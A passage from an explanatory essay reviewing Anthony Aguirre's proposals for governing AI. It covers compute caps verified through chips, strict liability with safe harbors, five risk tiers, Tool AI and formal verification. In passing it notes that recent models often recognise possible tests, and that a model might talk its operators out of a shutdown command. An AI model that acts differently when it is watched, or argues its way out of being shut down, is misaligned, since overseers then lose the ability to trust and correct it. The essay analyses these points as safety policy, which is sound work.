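4. Chips report to the agency as well as to their governor. The limits that members agree on become law in each country, and the agency can raise or lower them.

The order is sensible because the early steps create a way to verify limits before anyone has to trust a rival to obey them, and because the United States could begin without waiting for China. Reporting would also start with quarterly good-faith estimates and only later require cryptographic proof.

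Aguirre says that current chips can support a first version of the plan through software updates, but robust protection requires new generations of chips, and the old ones will keep working for years. Limits on connections between chips also depend on large models needing very fast links for training. If developers learn to train well across many small, distant clusters, restricting each chip to a list of permitted neighbours will be less effective.

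Aguirre admits that the plan looks a lot like nationalising computation. He answers that monitors need to see only how much computation a chip does, never the data or the model, and that governments taking over the most powerful AI would be worse. He also suggests spreading the power to give permission. If permission requires signatures from any three of five governors, no single government can switch off another's data centres. This protects better against one abusive governor than against a group of them.

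### Would the powers agree?

Aguirre doesn't think anyone can force a great power to give up a technology it badly wants. The United States and China would each have to decide independently that superintelligence is a bad idea, and an agreement would then assure each that the other was not cheating. His example is armies of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, which are probably possible but no military has developed. The comparison makes his case look slightly stronger than it is, since cloned soldiers would take about twenty years to grow up and militaries seem to have had little interest in them.

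The treaty proposal in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* relies on the precedent of nuclear arms control, including the US–Soviet agreements and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those agreements show that rivals can accept limits on weapons they value. But they left the superpowers with large arsenals, while a ban on superintelligence would require those leading in AI to give it up entirely. That may be easier in one respect, because nobody has it yet.

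Other advocates of a US–China agreement would accept much less than Aguirre wants. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo describes a slowdown in which only 8% of Americans would still have paid work by the mid-2030s. Aguirre wants AGI to stay unbuilt partly to prevent mass unemployment, so this plan would allow much of what he wants to avoid. *A Narrow Path* is stricter and would place all frontier AI development under a single international body. Aguirre says he would endorse that plan too, but that it needs even more political will than his own.

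The best-known sign of such will is the Statement on Superintelligence, which FLI organised in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The aim appeals to people who agree on little else, and the signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. But the statement does not mention chips or caps on computation, and support for a ban in principle may shrink once governments start licensing computation.

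### How long a cap would last

A fixed cap on computation becomes less restrictive every year, because developers find ways to achieve the same result with less computation. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation required fell 2.5-fold a year. If the same rate applies to the most capable AI, a model as good as today's 10^27 FLOP model will need 4 × 10^26 FLOP after one year, about 6 × 10^25 after three, and 10^25 after five, a level at which he proposes to require only a report. Aguirre says that at this rate a computation limit would not be useful for very long.

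The price of a given level of chip performance also fell about 30% a year, according to the study he cites. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of a given capability about 46-fold in three years. A $460 million training run would then cost $10 million, which many more companies, and eventually criminals, can afford.

The agency would have to lower the cap tenfold every two and a half years to hold capability steady, and Aguirre would give it the power to do so. But each cut would outlaw systems that were legal when built and that customers had come to rely on, so the agency would face the strongest opposition when it needed to act.

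Some critics of slowing AI down also warn of an "overhang". Chips and methods keep improving while a cap limits models, so if the agreement collapses, developers can make all at once the progress they would otherwise have made gradually. Under Aguirre's plan, the agency raises the limit gradually and only with strong guarantees of safety, but the plan does not address a sudden collapse. A cap that also limited the stock of chips would leave a smaller overhang.

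The largest training runs may also have passed the cap already. Aguirre wrote in 2023 that they had grown 100-million-fold in ten years, or about sixfold a year. If the largest run of early 2025 used 10^26 FLOP and growth continued at that pace, the first run above 10^27 would have come around the middle of 2026. This date is an extrapolation, and it is hard to check because companies rarely publish their totals. Mandatory reporting would show whether any run has exceeded 10^27 FLOP, and it is the part of his plan that would still be useful if he is wrong about the cap.

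Aguirre presents the cap as a way to gain time. When Clearer Thinking asked him in July 2025 what governments should regulate, he still said that regulating computation was the way to prevent a runaway, "at least in the short term". He has since emphasized other measures. The summary of a 2026 Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, lists liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation among his proposals. It doesn't mention compute caps, but a short summary is weak evidence that he has dropped them.

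### Limiting capability instead

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and his co-founder Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. These limits would not loosen as methods improve. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

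Their suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is about ten. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Because perplexity measures what training achieved rather than what went into it, a company that found a more efficient method would reach the limit sooner instead of avoiding it.

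Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score. Such training can make a model much better at reasoning or acting on its own without making it much better at predicting text.

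Aguirre's count holds up well against that last objection because it includes reinforcement learning along with all other training. A regulator can also apply it earlier, by estimating the computation in a planned run and refusing permission before the model exists. A company can measure perplexity only on a model it has at least partly trained, and Aguirre thinks that by then the pressure to use the model, and the temptation to steal it, will be enormous. OpenAI's proposal is clearly better on efficiency. A regulator could use both, relying on computation to decide which runs need permission and on capability tests to decide when to lower the computation limit, provided the tests cover far more than text prediction.

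## Liability, licensing and Tool AI

A cap on computation high enough to allow useful AI may also allow dangerous AGI. Computation is only a rough predictor of capability, as capability is of danger, so in *Keep the Future Human* Aguirre adds a test based on a system's characteristics. He thinks the worst risks come from the triple intersection of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he bases his proposed liability and licensing rules on that intersection.

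Systems with just one of these properties are familiar. An auction-bidding bot acts by itself but does only one simple thing. A small language model can discuss anything, though not very well. Systems with two are more useful and harder to manage. A system with all three could replace people wholesale, because until now only people have had the combination.

Autonomy worries Aguirre most. On Clearer Thinking he said that a system that must keep asking for instructions runs at its user's speed, while an autonomous one can run at fifty times that speed, or as fifty copies at once. He called control and autonomy "almost antithetical", because control needs human input and autonomy means carrying on without it.

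### Strict liability and safe harbors

In most American lawsuits over accidents, the victim has to prove that somebody was careless. The law makes an exception for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting rock with dynamite, where a company must pay for the damage it causes however careful it was. Aguirre wants legislatures to treat building and running triple-intersection systems as abnormally dangerous too. Carelessness would be very hard to prove, because nobody fully understands how these systems work and several companies may have contributed to one.

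Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies would then divide it among themselves. It would apply to those who build and host a system, but not to its users. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre wants personal liability because lawsuits take years and tend to end in fines too small to matter to a giant company. Judges could also order a company to stop training or running a system that endangers the public.

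A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability through any one of five safe harbors:

- **Weak:** the system performs below expert level at its intended tasks.
- **Narrow:** it has a fixed and quite limited range of tasks.
- **Passive:** it can do very little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.
- **Controllable:** its developer can prove that it is safe, or show that the expected harm is negligible.
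- **Small:** it stays at least ten times below the compute caps, so at most 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for running.

For the first four, the developer submits a safety case to an agency or an accredited auditor. For the last, credible estimates of computation are enough, whatever the system can do. This computation test looks like the weakest part of the scheme, because a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today will eventually need only 10^26 as methods improve, and its developer could then escape strict liability by submitting an estimate. Lowering the caps would lower this threshold too, but regulators would have to keep up with the improvements.

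Aguirre starts with liability because it can take effect faster than new regulation. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. Developers are already liable for some of the harm they cause, so a legislature could raise the standard for the most dangerous systems immediately and work out technical details later. Once regulations exist, complying with them would give developers a safe harbor.

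### Harms too large to pay for

Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year. But the owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $500 million a year, and they have no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. Liability therefore provides a twentieth of the deterrent it should, and it can't be enforced at all if the accident kills everyone.

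Aguirre says companies hope to capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating labour. Even 1% would be a trillion dollars a year, a gain for which a company might reasonably risk bankruptcy.

Joint and several liability helps by making other companies liable too, but they couldn't pay for a global catastrophe either. Prison is a stronger threat to an executive than a fine for the company. But Aguirre reserves personal liability for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, so an executive who followed normal industry practice and turned out to be wrong would probably escape it.

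Legislators could close some of the gap. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. If the company in the example above had a one-in-ten chance of such a near miss each year, an extra penalty of $95 billion per near miss would make up the missing $9.5 billion a year, and the company could afford to pay it. This works only for dangers that are preceded by smaller accidents, and a runaway to superintelligence might not be.

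Aguirre writes that liability is ultimately "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risks to the public. He hopes it will discourage companies from building AGI until regulation is ready. Liability should work much better for harms that a company can pay for, such as fraud or a damaging cyberattack by an agent.

### AI liability law

The European Union has come closer than the United States to what Aguirre wants. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must still show that the product was defective, though a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. Under Aguirre's rule, a developer of AGI would pay even if nobody could identify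 a defect.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Aguirre finds the EU's AI Act useful but too limited. He says its enforcement against American companies is weak, it exempts military AI, and it doesn't treat AGI as an unacceptable risk.

Americans harmed by AI rely mainly on the ordinary accident law of each state. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with a product liability claim against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. That September, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people bring such claims under federal law. California's SB 53, also from 2025, makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it caps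 fines at $1 million per violation, the kind of penalty Aguirre considers too small to matter. None of these measures would treat advanced AI as abnormally dangerous.

### Five risk tiers

Aguirre wants licensing to do what liability can't. He sorts AI into five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4, with stricter requirements at each level.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
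| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limited risk of major harm, plus required safeguards |
| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

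A system is strong in autonomy if it can do long, real-world tasks without much oversight, or if someone could easily adapt it to do so. It is strong in generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't trained for. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do this across a broad range of tasks.

AlphaFold beats experts at predicting protein shapes, but it is narrow and passive, so it belongs in RT-1. GPT-4 is also in RT-1 because Aguirre lists it as strong in generality but not in autonomy or intelligence. He describes self-driving cars as autonomous but neither general nor very smart, which puts them in RT-1 too. By his definition, though, a car that drives as well as an expert is also strong in intelligence, so it belongs in RT-2.

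Claude Fable 5.2, the Anthropic model tested on freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, probably belongs in RT-3. It is general and can work through long tasks alone, and Aguirre already counted o3 as strong in intelligence in early 2025. One objection is that it fails most of the projects, so it doesn't match experts across a broad range. If its training used more than 10^27 FLOP, it would be in RT-4 regardless.

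RT-3 therefore starts well below full AGI, which has to match top experts at nearly everything. This makes the licensing plan stricter than it looks, because some agents already in use would have needed a licence. But the plan is also more permissive than the call to close the Gates suggests. Aguirre presents his rules as a way to maintain a "prohibition on full AGI and superintelligence", yet he prohibits only RT-4 outright, so a company could legally build an AGI below the caps if it satisfied the regulator. The campaign site Keep the Future Human is clearer, and says that such systems must not be built "until we can guarantee they are secure".

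The conditions require the developer to show that the system is controllable, aligned with human values, secure against cyberattack and robust to malicious use, and that it has a kill switch nobody can remove. Developers don't yet know how to guarantee all of this, so a strict regulator would in effect ban AGI for now. But Aguirre leaves the acceptable level of risk to the authorities, so a lenient regulator could approve it. If that regulator accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance over fifty years would be about 40%.

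The timing is also a problem. RT-3 developers need an approved plan before training, but they don't have to provide the guarantee until just before deployment. Elsewhere, Aguirre wants guarantees before development for the most capable systems, and he warns that building a system first and then deciding whether it is unsafe is "a dangerous road". A developer might already be using the system internally by the time the guarantee is due. Requiring the guarantee before training would fit his argument better.

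### What Aguirre would build instead

Tool AI covers any useful AI that stays outside the triple intersection or comes with guaranteed control. It includes narrow scientific systems, passive "oracles" that answer questions, general assistants at about human level, and "competent but narrow and controllable agents". Not all of these are safe; Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

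Aguirre discussed Tool AI as the alternative to AGI, and the incentives of AI companies, on the Future of Life Institute podcast of 13 March 2025. He returned to those incentives at more length on Clearer Thinking in July 2025. He said the market mostly rewards systems that are smart, general and autonomous at once, although the cost of computation pushes companies a little towards lighter and narrower models. He thought government would have to supply the rest of the pressure. Saying "You don't need Einstein to pick your recipes", he explained that he would start from a problem and ask what sort of AI it needs.

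Narrow systems can do a great deal with very little computation. Training AlphaFold took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what GPT-4 took and a five-millionth of the cap. Aguirre also suggests using half of a system's training computation for general training and half for a few specialised skills, to make it superhuman at those skills and nearly human at everything else. He accepts that cures for all diseases would take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost".

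Aguirre also expects tools to be better for wages. He cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators in which automating parts of jobs raises both productivity and pay. Once AI can do nearly all of the work in the model, productivity keeps rising but wages collapse. Aguirre wants to stop before that point, though he still expects many people to lose their jobs.

For harder tasks, Aguirre would combine several AI models with ordinary software. Some parts might be black boxes, but none would be close to AGI. The parts would communicate in ways people could follow, even if less transparent ways were faster. Connected networks had worried him in 2023, but by 2025 he recommended them, provided people can inspect the connections and make the important decisions.

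Aguirre proposes an "Apollo project" for trustworthy AI instead of a "Manhattan project" for AGI. The US government would fund security features on chips, methods for proving that an AI system has properties such as a working off switch, the conversion of existing software into provably secure forms, and AI for science. He argues that a Manhattan project would hardly speed up AGI, since companies already spend so much on it, but would provoke China into starting its own.

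### Numbers and proofs

If a tool acts with some autonomy, Aguirre wants a guarantee that limits what it can do. By a guarantee he means a probability and a reason to believe it, which is how aviation engineers already work. The probabilities have to be very small because AI systems do so much. A system that fails once in a million requests and handles ten million a day will fail ten times a day. Testing can support such a probability only if the system behaves the same way outside the tests, and recent models often identify their situation as a possible test.

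Formal verification offers a stronger reason to trust a program than testing it on some inputs, because it proves mathematically that a property holds for every input the proof covers. An engineer states the property in a precise language, someone finds a proof, and a small program checks each step. Finding the proof is the hard part. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

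Aguirre predicted that AI would make formal software verification much easier, and it has. In October 2026, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic announced that its model Claude, in a project with its partner Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Some of the proofs show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is good evidence for the part of the Apollo project that would make ordinary software secure. The approach also suits Tool AI, because nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof if a simple program can check it.

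It is much weaker evidence that anyone can prove an AI model safe. "No memory errors" is easy to state precisely, but nobody knows how to state "aligned with human values" that way, let alone prove it about billions of weights. Engineers might prove that a shutdown command always stops the software around a model, but that wouldn't prove that the model won't talk its operators out of giving the command. The proofs also came from Claude, the kind of general-purpose AI that Aguirre's rules would regulate most heavily as it becomes more autonomous.

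### Do tools turn into agents?

Holden Karnofsky, who helped popularise the idea of tool AI, used Google Maps as his example. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on it.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents outperform tools, partly because people slow tools down. A trading program that has to wait for human approval loses to one that doesn't. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess matches between teams of humans and computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the computer and picked from its suggestions. By about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes.

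Second, Branwen argued that agency makes AI more intelligent. A system learns more efficiently if it can choose what to study, when to look something up and how long to think. Since an agent can always decide just to answer the question, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

The economic argument has held up well. Companies moved to agents once their models were good enough, because users want agents and they make business sense, as *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out. The argument about intelligence weakens Aguirre's case less. Reasoning models did improve by learning to manage their own thinking, but a system can choose how long to think without having permission to send emails or spend money.

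Aguirre doesn't expect tools to beat agents in a free market, and Branwen accepted that regulation might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain. It is unclear whether the law can keep tools and agents apart when turning a tool into an agent takes so little work. A short program can feed a model's answers back to it and carry out its commands, as AutoGPT did within weeks of GPT-4's release.

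The rules account for this by counting a system as passive only if modest modification wouldn't make it act autonomously. But very few highly capable general models could pass that test. Aguirre concedes in a note that pushing one of the three properties very hard tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that can't easily be made autonomous. If so, the smart, general oracle, one of his most attractive kinds of Tool AI, may rarely qualify as passive under the rules.

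He suggests that developers could get round the problem by weakening a model's ability to plan, or by training an oracle to avoid questions about what to do. Either change would make the AI less useful, because a doctor usually wants to know what to do. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* shows why such questions are risky. If someone asks a tool AI for the best way to reach a goal, the answer may well be to let the AI pursue the goal itself, since it is the most capable resource its owner has.

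Limited agents seem a more promising answer. Trading programs are among the most autonomous software in use, but firms restrict what they can do. Verified software could similarly limit an AI agent to a short list of permitted actions. For example, a company could let an agent reorder supplies up to a fixed amount without access to the rest of its accounts. This would be harder for an agent meant to do any office job, because the list would have to be long and many harmful actions are combinations of permitted ones. By May 2026 Aguirre was discussing agents directly, and a Future of Life Institute podcast episode from that month has a seven-minute segment on agents and accountability.

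The EA Forum post *LLMs as a planning overhang* raises a different worry, that language models used as tools may be fairly harmless but would make agents more powerful once those arrived. The post considers the odd conclusion that researchers should speed up agents and slow down tools, so that the first influential agents have less to work with. Speeding up agents would be reckless if governments can restrict them. If they can't, years of investment in better general-purpose tools would also make the eventual agents more capable. The narrow tools Aguirre favors are safer in this respect, because access to a tool like AlphaFold would improve an agent's ability to predict protein shapes but little else.
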